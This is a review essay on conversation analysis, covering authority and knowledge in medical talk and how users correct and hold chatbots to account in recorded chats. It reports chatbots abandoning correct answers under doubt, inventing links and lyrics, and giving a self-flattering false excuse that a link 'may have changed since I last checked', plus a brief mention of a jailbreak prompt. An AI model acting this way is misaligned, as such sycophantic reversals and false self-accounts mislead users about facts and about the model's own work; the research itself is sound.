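The right to decide what people will do is separate from the right to know. In *Deontic Authority in Interaction*, Stevanovic and Peräkylä (2012) analysed it in video recordings of workplace meetings in a church, looking at how staff proposed plans and how their colleagues responded. A colleague who responds to a plan also responds to the speaker's claim to be the one who makes it. If a pastor said, "We'll start with a hymn," a colleague who answered "Okay" would accept both the hymn and the pastor's right to choose it. If she answered "Yes, I think that would work," she would still accept the hymn, but would treat the choice as one that needed her approval.

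Deontic authority depends on other people. In *Deontic authority*, Stevanovic (2023) describes it as a relation between the person who has it, the people who accept it and the field in which they accept it. Nobody can acquire it just by using words like "must" and "should". Ekström and Stevanovic point out in *Conversation analysis and power* (2023) that a friend who says "You must see a doctor" usually leaves the choice to the listener.

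Stevanovic also distinguishes authority over the conversation, such as a chair's control of the agenda, from authority over what people do later. A patient may let the doctor run the visit and then not take the prescribed tablets. An assistant can steer in either way, by proposing the next topic or by telling the user to write to their landlord.

Doctors claim knowledge when they give a diagnosis and a right to decide when they recommend a treatment. This helps explain why they usually wait for the patient to respond to a recommendation but not to a diagnosis. The two kinds of authority often go together, because a doctor's right to prescribe rests largely on medical knowledge. They are easier to tell apart when people disagree.

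*Interactional practices in person-centred care* (Forsgren and Björkman, 2021) found 52 disagreements in 27 recorded sessions between a Swedish nurse and 17 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Some were about knowledge. The nurse told one man that people with the condition have trouble passing gas. He laughed a little and said, "that's not how I experience it", but added that it might be so. He said he passed a lot, though perhaps it had been waiting there for a long time. The nurse took up this idea and they ended in agreement, with the patient keeping his authority over what he felt and the nurse keeping hers over the explanation.

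People can also try to give authority away. Another patient felt fine, but so many professionals had asked her about stress that she began to wonder whether she had some "inner stress perhaps". The nurse disagreed and encouraged her to trust her own experience.

Other disagreements were about what the patient should do. Patients generally claimed the final say, and the nurse mostly accepted this. This pattern may not be typical, because the programme was meant to give patients more authority and one nurse, who is one of the study's two authors, held all the sessions.

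Speakers can also influence a decision by handing it over. Toerien (2026), in *It's your choice to make*, found that clinicians in British neurology clinics sometimes gave up the right to decide and tried to pass it to the patient. They did so for several purposes, including to keep pursuing the option they had recommended. A speaker who says "it's your choice" may therefore still be pressing for one outcome.

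### Parents who go against the doctor

Speakers can also use uncertainty to defend making a decision that would normally be someone else's. Cox (2023), in *Invoking Uncertainty*, analysed videos of 35 children's visits to a Southern California hospital to be monitored for seizures. Parents from 19 families brought up uncertainty about the diagnosis or treatment 52 times. In 44 of these cases, they were accounting for having gone against a doctor's advice or taken over a decision that doctors usually make.

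Five-year-old Ollie had been taking an epilepsy drug for seven months. A nurse, assuming a doctor had ordered the test, asked his mother whether "they" were just watching him overnight. "I requested this," his mother said. The nurse said "Oh", and his mother explained that the drug had a long list of side effects and she wanted to know whether he still needed it: "Is it gone? Is it working?" Then she asked, "wouldn't you want to know?", and the nurse agreed.

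Nobody in the room could have answered the mother's questions about the drug. By asking them, she presented the test as something any careful parent would want, without blaming the neurologist. Cox calls this a "no-fault" account. He adds that parents who explain themselves this way also acknowledge the doctor's authority, since they treat their own decision as needing an explanation.

Another mother, Jessica, blamed the doctors. Three clinicians had told her that her 16-year-old daughter was fainting because of low blood pressure, and she had insisted on a brain test anyway. When it showed some abnormal activity, she said to one of the doctors, "And you thought it was nothing." The senior doctor suggested that the girl might have two separate problems. Jessica replied that the test would never have happened if she had not asked, and the doctor began to defend the earlier judgment.

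Cox argues that uncertainty helps parents avoid this sort of conflict. The recordings are consistent with this claim, but the comparison rests largely on one mother, because open blame was very rare in these visits. Jessica also spoke after a result that partly supported her, while Ollie's mother was still waiting for one. Most of the families were white and well off, and other parents might not have received such a sympathetic hearing.

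Expressing self-doubt can also bring reassurance. A mother called Tori had not given her daughter a drug that a neurologist had recommended. When she asked a doctor to agree that it was good to have come for the test, the doctor said only that it wasn't hurting the child. Tori then said she was doubting her decision to bring her daughter, and the doctor replied, "I think it's a great thing that you brought her."

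Speakers can claim uncertainty they don't feel. One mother who had delayed her son's vaccinations told a doctor that vaccines might or might not cause autism, so she wanted to be cautious. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, but the doctor did not dispute her claim and asked whether the boy was on a delayed schedule. Phrases like "it might" sound like giving way, but this mother used them to defend a decision she had no intention of changing.

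### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Even its critics regard epistemics as the most influential new idea in CA for a decade. In 2016, Michael Lynch and Douglas Macbeth edited a special issue of *Discourse Studies* that attacked epistemics. They and their fellow critics objected that Heritage explains talk by an order of knowledge that only the analyst can see. CA had always required analysts to rely on what the participants show each other.

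In that issue, Lindwall and colleagues reexamined the transcripts Heritage had used as evidence. In one, a doctor asks, "Are you married?" The patient says no, the doctor says, "You're divorced", and the patient says, "Mm hm." Heritage explains that the patient hears "You're divorced" as a question because she is the authority on her own marital status. Lindwall and colleagues reply that the doctor is working through a list of questions and this is simply the next one. In another transcript, a woman phones a friend to say that some things have arrived from a shop. Heritage classes this as giving information because the caller is the one who knows, but she had begun by saying she had rung "to tell you".

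The critics also ask how an analyst can tell which speaker has which status. Heritage thinks it is usually obvious, since people generally treat one another as the authorities on their own lives. The critics' best counterexample is an argument between two friends. Debbie accuses Shelley of dropping her girlfriends for men, and Shelley asks when else she has ever done that. Heritage takes the question as rhetorical, because Shelley knows her own conduct best. But Debbie was there for some of it, and the two are arguing about whether Shelley behaves this way. Shelley then gives an example herself, a party she admits she missed because of a man. By treating Shelley as the one who knows, Heritage decides a point that the friends had not settled.

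In *Epistemics*, Heritage answers that people openly make, contest and defend claims to knowledge through the way they design their turns, and he considers the critics refuted. Clift and Raymond (2018), in *Actions in Practice*, defend the research on similar grounds, arguing that analysts reach these findings by the standard CA method of collecting many cases and comparing the wording and position of each turn. Heritage had earlier conceded that his approach risked producing generalisations that nobody could prove false, but he thought the gains were worth the risk. Macbeth has since continued the argument by criticising the work on assessments in *Does ethnomethodological CA have a 'soft underbelly'?*.

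Heritage wrote that to understand each other, people must "at all times be cognizant" of who knows what. The critics are right that his examples do not establish this claim, the strongest form of the theory, because the earlier turns often explain the examples just as well.

The order of turns doesn't explain everything either. Suppose the same doctor had looked up from a blood test at the same moment and said, "You're anaemic." The sentence would have had the same grammar and the same place in the conversation, but the patient would have heard it as news because the doctor is in a position to know. Lindwall and colleagues could answer that the blood test is part of the situation. They make a similar argument about Sidnell's example of the rain, saying that being in the park or in the house is context and need not be called knowledge. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how an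 analyst should describe the context and show that it mattered to the speakers.

Much of the work on stance withstands the criticism. The transcript shows Leslie changing "But you were-" into "were you out?" and the emergency caller retreating from "not injured" to "they say they're fine", so an analyst can report both changes without guessing what the speakers were thinking. But an analyst who labels the doctor K+ at the outset and then counts the patient's silence as deference has assumed the conclusion.

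The same caution applies to typed chats. A user who writes "So the warranty covers it" may be asking the assistant or telling it. If the assistant replies, "Yes, it does", and the user writes, "I know, I'm asking how to claim", the user has shown that they were telling it. If the user just moves on, an analyst may not be able to tell from the transcript.

Ekström and Stevanovic object that CA's rule is too strict. In a case of sexual harassment, for example, a researcher may have good reason to think one person holds power over the other even if neither shows it in the talk. Less serious cases raise the same difficulty. A patient who says "okay" to a doctor may agree, or may just want to go home.

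## Whether concepts from human talk apply to a machine

Conversation analysts developed their terms by studying people, who understand what others say to them and are accountable for their replies. A chat assistant's messages fill the same places in a conversation as a person's, but researchers disagree about whether they are answers, apologies or claims in the same sense. The disagreement goes back to the first chatbot, in the 1960s, and to an older experiment that used no computer.

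### Random answers and ELIZA

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. CA developed alongside it. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of experiments he began in 1946. In a version from the late 1950s, he told participants that they were trying out a new form of psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a counsellor about a serious personal problem. The counsellor could answer only yes or no, and the answers were random. After each answer, the participants reflected aloud on what they had heard while the microphone was off.

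The participants still heard advice. Suppose a student asks whether to leave college and hears "no", then asks whether to stay until graduation and hears "no" again. The student may conclude that the counsellor wants them to finish the year and then reconsider. Garfinkel's participants reasoned like this throughout, looking for a pattern and waiting for later answers to clear up earlier ones. They reported that they could tell what the counsellor meant, and the effort usually left them more satisfied with the exchange.

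Garfinkel explained such results by what he called trust conditions. In any shared activity, people assume that everyone is following the same rules and that the others assume this too. They also treat one another as competent and sincere until they have reason not to, and they let small oddities pass in the hope that later turns will explain them. The participants made these assumptions even though the source they were dealing with satisfied none of them.

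ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966, benefited from the same assumptions. The program searched a typed message for keywords and fitted them into ready-made sentences. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions. In *Talking Cure*, Weizenbaum gives a dialogue in which the client types "You are afraid of me" and ELIZA replies, "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". When the program found no keyword, it could reply "Please go on". A therapist can say such things without seeming ignorant, so the script hid how little the program could do.

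Some users believed ELIZA understood them, and office workers who knew it was a program still wanted time alone with it. Weizenbaum called this "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, disagreed. He argued that the program supplied only half of each exchange and that users supplied the rest, using the same methods they use with other people. He regarded the meaning they found as real, because he thought meaning between two people arises the same way.

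In 1969 Garfinkel tried to make a similar program, LYRIC, fail. In one session he typed "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots, like a speaker searching for words, until the program printed "MACHINE DOWN". A person would probably have waited or asked what was wrong. Garfinkel seems to have stopped the sessions for lack of a grant. His archive holds only fifteen of them, so his account of chatbots rests largely on his earlier work with people.

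Garfinkel and Weizenbaum were partly answering different questions. Weizenbaum asked whether users were right about the machine, and Garfinkel asked how they made sense of it. In a 1964 argument about whether sociologists should treat witches as real, Garfinkel told a colleague, "You god damn better believe in witches." He meant that sociologists should explain how people come to treat witches as real. This approach suits CA, but it leaves out whether users received any advice, which matters for influence. A student who leaves college because of random answers has made sense of them but has received no advice. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant understood the problem.

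The random answers are also an extreme case. A language model's reply depends on what the user wrote and often contains accurate information, so users of current assistants have to supply much less of the meaning themselves.

### Repair without understanding

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, challenged a more recent chatbot, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. They asked it whether 9791 is a prime number, meaning one that can be divided evenly only by itself and 1. It is prime, but ChatGPT said it was not, because 97 times 101 is 9797, which is a different number. When they asked, "Are you sure?", ChatGPT apologised, said it had misspoken and confirmed that 9791 was prime. When they asked, "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and returned to its first answer, with the same irrelevant multiplication.

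Between people, "Are you sure?" invites the other person to check their answer. ChatGPT's replies were worded as if it had checked, with phrases such as "Upon reevaluating", but each new answer moved away from what the user had just questioned. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the system followed the direction implied by the user's words rather than reaching a view of its own.

Pütz and Esposito describe how ChatGPT handles corrections as "repair without understanding". When a person corrects a misunderstanding, the other party normally goes back to the earlier turn and sees another way to take it. To test whether ChatGPT does this, Pütz and Esposito told it, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT took "it" to be the violin and offered sympathy. They then tried several corrections. When they wrote that they had meant the bottle, not the violin, ChatGPT apologised and retold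 the accident correctly. When they wrote only that "the other thing" broke and left small pieces of glass, it apologised and said that someone had dropped a bottle, which doesn't fit the original story. When they mentioned the glass without objecting to anything, ChatGPT switched from the violin to the bottle without acknowledging the change. The replies also reused wording from the user's latest message, which suggested to them that the system was not reconsidering the first one.

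These exchanges are dated, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Even then, when Pütz and Esposito kept asking about 9791, the model returned to the right answer and stayed with it. Anyone can check whether 9791 is prime by trying to divide it by each of the 25 primes below 100. A current model can do those divisions in its intermediate reasoning or run a short program, so it has a result to rely on when a user expresses doubt. Only controlled tests can show how often current models still abandon correct claims.

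Pütz and Esposito treat ChatGPT's mistakes as signs that it did not understand, so a better model that handled every version of the violin story should count as some evidence against them. They would probably not accept this, because they follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication requires only that the receiver can make something of a message, whatever produced it. On that view, even faultless repair would show only skill at communicating. Their claim that chatbots lack understanding then depends mainly on the theory, and they present the exchanges as illustrations of it.

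Conversation analysts can still use the user's next message as evidence of how the user took a reply, but the assistant's next message is harder to use as evidence. When an assistant writes "I misspoke", it sounds like an account of what went wrong, even though it need not correspond to anything in the software. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, calls this pattern performative accountability.

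### Epistemic status, authority and trust

ChatGPT sounded equally certain when it said 9791 was prime and when it said it was not. An assistant's wording therefore displays an epistemic stance, whatever lies behind it. It is less clear whether an assistant can have epistemic status. Status depends on who the parties themselves think is knowledgeable, so a user who asks an assistant about consumer law and accepts the answer has given it high status on that subject. Whether it deserves that status cannot be settled from a transcript and is a question for philosophers and tests of accuracy.

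Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two accounts of epistemic authority. The first requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. The second, a functional account that Lange attributes to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, requires only that an authority be in a better position than the other party to provide reliable knowledge. On the functional account, a program that finds cancers on scans more accurately than doctors could qualify even if it believes nothing. Lange thinks AI systems already plainly serve as authorities, and that this is a reason to reject accounts that require beliefs.

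One could object that a thermometer detects a child's fever more reliably than a parent does, yet nobody calls it an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to this kind of objection that a thing can be both an instrument and an expert. Chat assistants seem to fall between the two. Users can ask an assistant for reasons and argue with it, which they cannot do with a thermometer. But a thermometer's maker can state how far off its readings may be, while an assistant's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question.

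This variation is one reason Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that readers have good grounds for believing what a chatbot tells them. Magnus examines five common grounds for believing a source one doesn't know personally, including the source's authority and style. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have authority, because it has a model of how people write and no concern for whether the result is true. As for style, someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a language model can produce the style without the knowledge.

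Readers also ask whether a claim is plausible, which helps them reject nonsense, such as ChatGPT's explanation that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Plausibility is a weaker reason to accept a claim, because a chatbot may word a guess and a fact in the same way. Testing a source on familiar topics can also mislead readers. ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science well and then get the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis badly wrong. Finally, readers look for agreement between sources, which asking the same chatbot twice does not provide. In a 2023 case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had cited were real. It replied that they were in legal databases, which it could not consult, and the decisions did not exist.

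The objection to treating chatbots as authorities has weakened the most. Many assistants now search the web and link to pages that a reader can check. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers, not just plausible ones. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) nevertheless make an even stronger objection, arguing that a language model only moves from one likely token to the next and that nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones.

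An experiment that Magnus discusses counts against this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on written records of Othello games and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a model of what the text describes. Magnus answers that a chatbot's training mixes games with every other kind of writing, so any such model may be unreliable. That is a reasonable worry about an assistant's accuracy, but it does not show that an assistant has only words.

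Magnus's point about style is more convincing, because a fluent answer about consumer law reads much the same whether it is right or wrong. On accountability, Koskinen (2023) notes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers of science largely accept that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If Ben is wrong about the pharmacy's hours, Ana can complain to him and rely on him less in future. A user can complain to an assistant too, but apologizing has no consequences for the assistant.

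Lange proposes that users weigh even a reliable system's output together with their other evidence, rather than let it replace their own judgment. In Lange's view, they should not defer when the question lies outside the system's tested field, when it has shown recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they know something it probably did not take into account. The last condition applied to the Swedish patient who told his nurse "that's not how I experience it", and it applies to anyone who asks an assistant about their own symptoms. Lange also worries that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when an expert may be wrong. Chat assistants do produce expressions of self-doubt, but ChatGPT's apologies over 9791 did not indicate which answer was wrong, because it took back the right answer as readily as the wrong one.

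Analysts can describe a chat without first settling whether human concepts apply to a machine. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI in social epistemology, proposes a model that treats AI systems as if they were people giving testimony, and uses the human vocabulary only within that model. A conversation analyst can similarly write that an assistant "claims" or "yields" authority and mean only that its words would count as claiming or yielding it if a person had written them at that point in the chat.

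### The user's part in the answer

Garfinkel showed that users help make sense of a machine's output. With a language model, they also help produce it, because each reply depends on what they have written so far. Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, argues that most users overlook this. Assistants commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check the answers. In Ximenes's view, this notice encourages users to see themselves as outside inspectors, even though their own questions, objections and earlier chats have shaped the answers.

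The main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who published an essay in May 2026 concluding, after three days of conversation with Claude, that it was conscious. He had named it "Claudia" and kept his doubts to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. Ximenes argues that scientific training offers little protection against this mistake because it doesn't teach people how language models work, and that a famous person's mistake spreads further than other people's.

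The exchange about 9791 shows that the mechanism is real. A user who takes the second answer as independent confirmation has missed the effect of asking "Are you sure?" But how much users contribute varies a great deal. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol adds almost nothing to the answer, while someone who spends three days discussing whether the assistant has feelings may add a lot. One public case also cannot show how many users overlook their influence, or how much knowing about it would change.

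As further evidence, Ximenes reports suggesting to a model that it was being defensive of Dawkins. The model agreed and attributed this to a bias towards respected figures in its training data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's explanation of its earlier replies is unreliable, and a sycophantic model would have agreed anyway. Ximenes's own argument also implies that the user helped to shape the model's answer.

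### What typed chat leaves out

Most research on assistants uses typed chats, which lack many of the details that analysts rely on. Analysts can't see a user's gaze, so they can't tell whether the user was reading closely or looking at another window. Users also can't overlap with the assistant's turn, as Vera did with Jenny, to show that they already held the opinion.

Typed logs also lose self-repair, though this loss is less obvious. When Leslie changed "But you were-" to "were you out?", the recording kept her first attempt. If she had been typing, she could have deleted the first words, and the log would show only a question. In his notes on LYRIC, Garfinkel similarly distinguished working through a conversation for the first time from the "docile" text that remains afterwards.

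Some logs do record when each message arrived. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of shared chatbot conversations, includes message times for its ChatGPT and Grok conversations. Users took longer on average to respond to longer replies, but length explained very little of the variation in delays. During a delay, the user may have been thinking, checking the answer or doing something unrelated, so an analyst cannot treat it like the two seconds of silence after which a doctor revises a recommendation.

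A chat log leaves out less than a transcript of speech with the timing removed. Neither party to a typed chat could hear the other's tone or see a face, so the words on the screen were most of what the user had to go on. But the analyst can't see what the user did between messages, and so misses much of the evidence of hesitation, doubt and reluctant agreement.

Timing matters again with voice assistants, though it works differently than it does between people. *Human Latency Conversational Turns for Spoken Avatar Systems* (2024) cites a 2009 study by Tanya Stivers and colleagues that found an average gap of 239 milliseconds between turns in English conversation. When OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model in May 2024, the headline figure for voice was an average response time of 320 milliseconds, as Live in the Future reports. Federico Rossano, a researcher on social interaction, has complained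 that OpenAI treated the average gap as a target, even though variation in the gap carries meaning. An assistant that always answers after the same delay cannot use timing to sound keen or doubtful.

Later measurements support Rossano's point. *People Making Conversation* (2026) reports tests of GPT Realtime, an OpenAI voice system. The middle half of its response times fell within a range of less than a tenth of a second. The system also began speaking during 69 per cent of people's pauses longer than 2.5 seconds, compared with 5 per cent of those under 0.8 seconds. A person who stops to find words for something difficult is therefore likely to lose the turn.

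People also time their replies differently with an AI. Language learners in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) took an average of 0.61 seconds to start speaking after an AI and 0.32 seconds after a human partner. Much of the difference came from the AI's longer turns, so an analyst who interpreted the extra delay as doubt would often be wrong.

Newer voice systems can listen and speak at the same time, and some make more hesitation sounds. TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice* reports 20 "hmmms" in about five minutes. When a person says "hmm" before an answer, it often means that the question is hard or the answer unwelcome. Analysts would have to find out whether an assistant's "hmm" also goes with hard questions or unwelcome answers.

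### Doubts about studying AI with conversation analysis

Some of the strongest reservations come from within the field. Stuart Reeves, a computer scientist at Nottingham who has used CA to study voice assistants, sets out several in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). AI researchers use words such as "understanding" and "recognition" in technical senses, which then blend back into the everyday ones. Ethnomethodologists in the 1990s considered this a category mistake that better technology could not fix. Reeves fears that the two fields may only talk past each other if they mean different things by "understanding".

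Reeves also warns against "agentification", in which people see a system as a marvel that acts on its own and forget those who built it and keep it working. CA could add to this problem, because a transcript that lists "User" and "Assistant" as the speakers leaves out the company that wrote the system prompt and the raters whose choices shaped the replies. Another danger is that designers will adopt CA as one more method for improving products and drop the ideas behind it. Something similar happened to Lucy Suchman's 1987 study of photocopier users, which researchers in human-computer interaction turned into a theory she had not proposed.

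One reply to these doubts is that analysts can observe what users do, whatever the machine is. Korbut's *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* analyses 100 phone calls to a chatbot at a Russian city's call centre. The chatbot only matched keywords, but callers treated it as a listener with limited hearing, slowing down or cutting a request to a single word. One woman asked for a phone number and heard nothing, because the program waited four seconds before each turn. She took the silence as a problem with her wording and rephrased the request twice. Korbut argues that an exchange is a conversation if at least one party can understand every turn as part of a conversation.

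Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything counts*, found a related pattern among users of robots and recent voice agents, who behaved as though anything they said might count as a turn. Analysts can describe this behavior without deciding whether the machine understands anything.

Korbut's definition is broad enough that Garfinkel's participants, who were receiving random answers, would also count as having a conversation. It justifies studying the user's side of a chat but leaves the question open for the assistant's side. Reeves asks whether analysts who know more about the technology than the participants do should still rely only on what the participants understand. That rule would be too strict for research on influence. If a company has instructed its assistant to recommend the company's own products, a user who has never seen the instruction cannot react to it, so the user's messages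 will not reveal it.

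## Turn-by-turn studies of real chats with assistants

Conversation analysts studied robots and voice assistants for years before they turned to chatbots. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 studies from 1994 to 2022 that applied ethnomethodology or conversation analysis to people's dealings with AI. Of these, 27 were about robots, 13 were about voice interfaces such as Alexa, and only two were about chatbots. Both chatbot studies were experiments, and neither chatbot used a language model. Only 11 of the 53 studies recorded interactions that would have taken place without the researchers. The reviewers last searched for papers on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so they were unlikely to find any about it.

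More studies have appeared since, but there are still few. Rudaz and colleagues recorded people talking to ChatGPT's voice mode at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. Other researchers have asked volunteers for their typed chats or searched public collections of chats.

### Finding out what the chatbot can do

For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 chats that 45 people in the United States had with GPT-3.5 between October 2023 and March 2024. The participants already used chatbots but did not work in computing. They could write about anything and chose which chats to submit.

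In 72 per cent of the chats, the user did something Okada interprets as exploring what the system was or could do. One person typed "WHAT IS THIS?" and then asked whether it was safe, and the chatbot replied that it was. In 14 per cent of the chats, users quizzed it with easy questions or ones they could already answer. In 22 per cent, they checked whether it could do something before asking for it, as in "Do you know anything about knitting?" Analysts call this a pre-request, and between people it spares the other person from having to refuse.

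Okada takes the pre-requests as a hint that users treated the chatbot as having a social standing to protect. Users may also have had a practical reason for them. In 2023 many people did not know what a chatbot could do, and asking a short question first could save them from typing out a long request that it could not handle.

Okada also examined 58 chats from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies, and found such exploration in only 21 per cent. Okada describes the Arena users as experts and suggests that non-experts explore more, but people who visit a site to rank replies also have less reason to ask what they are talking to.

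Users also change with practice. Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, had 32 Hungarian speakers chat with a bot in English on three consecutive days. Over the 96 conversations, participants changed how they opened and closed a chat, how direct they were and how they repaired misunderstandings. Okada's chats, which date from when the technology was new, may therefore be a poor guide to what experienced users do now.

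### WildChat and the search for errors

The largest source for this kind of work has been WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free, anonymous access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who consented to data collection at the start of each chat. About three-quarters of the chats are with GPT-3.5. A later release has 4.8 million chats and includes newer models, but researchers still use the original. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), for example, takes its main sample from it to study how people and models adapt their language to each other.

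WildChat users are probably not typical. They found the service on Hugging Face, a website for machine-learning developers, and they knew that someone was collecting what they wrote.

For a master's thesis at Radboud University, Erdal used WildChat to study how people respond when they notice that a chatbot is wrong. He wanted users with their own reasons for asking, unlike Pütz and Esposito, who had made up their questions about 9791 to test ChatGPT. He kept only English chats with at least six turns, no computer code and little offensive content, which left 97,729 chats.

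Erdal first searched for user messages that began with words like "no" or "actually", or had a word like "wrong" in the first sentence. He found four suitable chats this way and a fifth while browsing. In these chats, the assistant tended to begin its reply to a correction with an apology, so he then searched for pairs of consecutive assistant replies that both apologised near the start. He read 161 matches and found 19 more chats. He analysed six of the 24 chats in detail.

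### Four ways of pursuing an error

Users often stated what they knew to be true, which analysts call a counterinforming. Some did so gently. When the chatbot gave the asteroid Perdix the wrong catalogue number, the user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" By phrasing the correction as a question, the user allowed that they might be mistaken.

Another, blunter user had asked for a paragraph about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case in which a patient won the right to refuse the treatment keeping her alive. The chatbot wrote about a teenager whose parents refused her blood transfusions. The user said this was incorrect and that the case was about the right to withdraw care. The chatbot apologised, agreed, and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted her feeding tube removed. "No she chose to withdraw care herself," the user wrote. The chatbot said the user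 was correct, then wrote that the woman had been in a coma and unable to make her own decisions.

The chatbot yielded epistemic authority to the user by saying "you are correct", but then gave an account that contradicted the user's correction. An analyst who counted only apologies and agreements would have recorded two successful corrections. The user then pasted about 175 words of accurate information, which the chatbot paraphrased.

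A third user told the chatbot it was wrong but at first withheld the right answer. Between people, this can be a hostile move, because it holds the other person responsible for not knowing better. The user quoted some lines from the hymn "Babylon is Fallen", and the chatbot named a different hymn. "Thats not the right song," the user wrote. The chatbot apologised and named another wrong hymn just as confidently, and after "thats wrong" it named a third. When the user finally gave the title in capital letters, the chatbot replied that the lines did not come from that hymn.

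The same user's second method was to test the chatbot with a question whose answer they knew. The chatbot had just described what the lyrics were about, so the user asked for the lyrics. It supplied seven verses, then two more when the user rejected those. Erdal could not find either version online. Unlike a teacher, who usually wants the pupil to succeed, this user seems to have been trying to expose the chatbot.

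Users also asked the chatbot why it had made a mistake and suggested the reason themselves. The Perdix user asked, "did you hallucinate?" Erdal calls this an ascriptive B-event question. A B-event is something that the other party, B, is supposed to know and the speaker is not, such as B's reasons for acting, which people normally treat as B's to explain. The chatbot denied hallucinating and blamed an "error in the information provided". The user, who already considered the chatbot unreliable, rejected this explanation and pointed out that AI hallucination was widely known.

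Some users complained. One had been trying to get around the restrictions on an iPad and had received a series of broken links. "Are these fake websites you made?" they asked. The chatbot replied, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading them. The user's last message was "Dick move dude".

Erdal argues that this confession led the user to see a series of failed links as deliberate deception. But the user had begun the chat with a long prompt that was designed to defeat the chatbot's safety rules and told it to make up answers when it didn't know them. The admission that the links were fake was therefore accurate, but the suggestion that the chatbot had set out to deceive the user lacked support.

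### The laptop drivers

The other complaint comes from a chat with GPT-3.5 in April 2023. The user wanted to improve their laptop's performance in games and asked the chatbot to read the laptop's manual. The chatbot apologised and said it did not have access to it. The user accepted this explanation, writing "Got it," and asked for a link to the manufacturer's driver page.

The chatbot could not look this up either, but it answered "Yes, of course!" and gave a link. The user had just seen it decline one request, so they had some reason to think it would have declined this one too if it couldn't help.

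The user said the page could not be found and added, "I think that link is wrong." Since the error message left little doubt, "I think" probably softened the criticism. The chatbot apologised and gave what it called the correct link. This was the same address with a different product number, and it didn't work either.

In the next message, the user dropped "I think" and wrote, "It is wrong again." They still tried to solve the problem by asking for the link from the manufacturer's Japanese website. The chatbot apologised for the inconvenience and gave the previous address with the language and country codes changed to Japanese ones.

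After the third failure, the user stopped trying to fix the problem. They wrote "wrong again", said they would have to find the page themselves, and added, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." Here the user treats the chatbot both as a machine they have and as a "mister" they can tell off. Erdal coins "socioinstrument" for something users treat as both a faulty tool and a party responsible for its faults.

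The chatbot apologised instead of offering a fourth link, and wrote, "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked." It had no access to the web, so it had not checked any link. The user did not respond to this explanation, and the chat continued for another 30 turns on other subjects. The transcript therefore does not show whether the user believed it.

### Performative accountability

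Erdal uses the laptop chat as a main example of performative accountability. When a user treats an error as something that needs explaining, the chatbot produces text that reads as an explanation. The model has no memory of why it produced the earlier reply, so the explanation can be as wrong as the reply itself. In the laptop chat, the explanation also made the chatbot look better than the truth would have, because it blamed a change to the website.

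In the Nancy B. chat, the chatbot apologised for errors only when the user explicitly corrected them. It apologised when the user said that a paragraph was wrong. Later it claimed that Nancy B.'s parents had disagreed with her decision, which contradicted the text the user had pasted in. The user only asked for a new version that didn't mention her family, and the chatbot supplied one without apologising.

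This fits Erdal's claim that the chatbot's replies mirror how users treat its mistakes. But one comparison is limited evidence, and two of his other chats complicate the claim. The chatbot repeatedly denied that it had hallucinated, and it rejected the correct title of the hymn. Users got replies in the form of an answer or explanation, but could not count on the chatbot to agree with them. Performative accountability describes how such replies are worded and does not predict when a chatbot will give up a claim.

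ELIZA usually failed when users challenged it, because its stock phrases did not fit their complaints. A language model can produce a fitting apology or excuse for almost any complaint. Erdal suggests that holding a chatbot to account may therefore make it seem more competent. This is plausible, but testing it would require evidence of what users thought afterwards, which WildChat does not have.

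Both models in Erdal's data are now obsolete. Current assistants can often search the web, so they make fewer mistakes like the laptop one, but their explanations have become harder to judge. If an assistant writes that a link has changed since it last checked, it may really have opened the page earlier in the chat. An analyst would need the record of its searches to check, and a saved transcript may not include it.

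### What a long reply leaves the user to say

Even when an assistant makes no mistake, the form of its reply affects what the user does next. In one recorded call to a holiday company, a customer explains why she is phoning instead of using the website. She calls herself "a lady of a certain age", and the salesperson laughs briefly. The customer adds that she doesn't know what she has pressed, and the salesperson laughs again. Then the customer says, "I'm trying t'do a booking."

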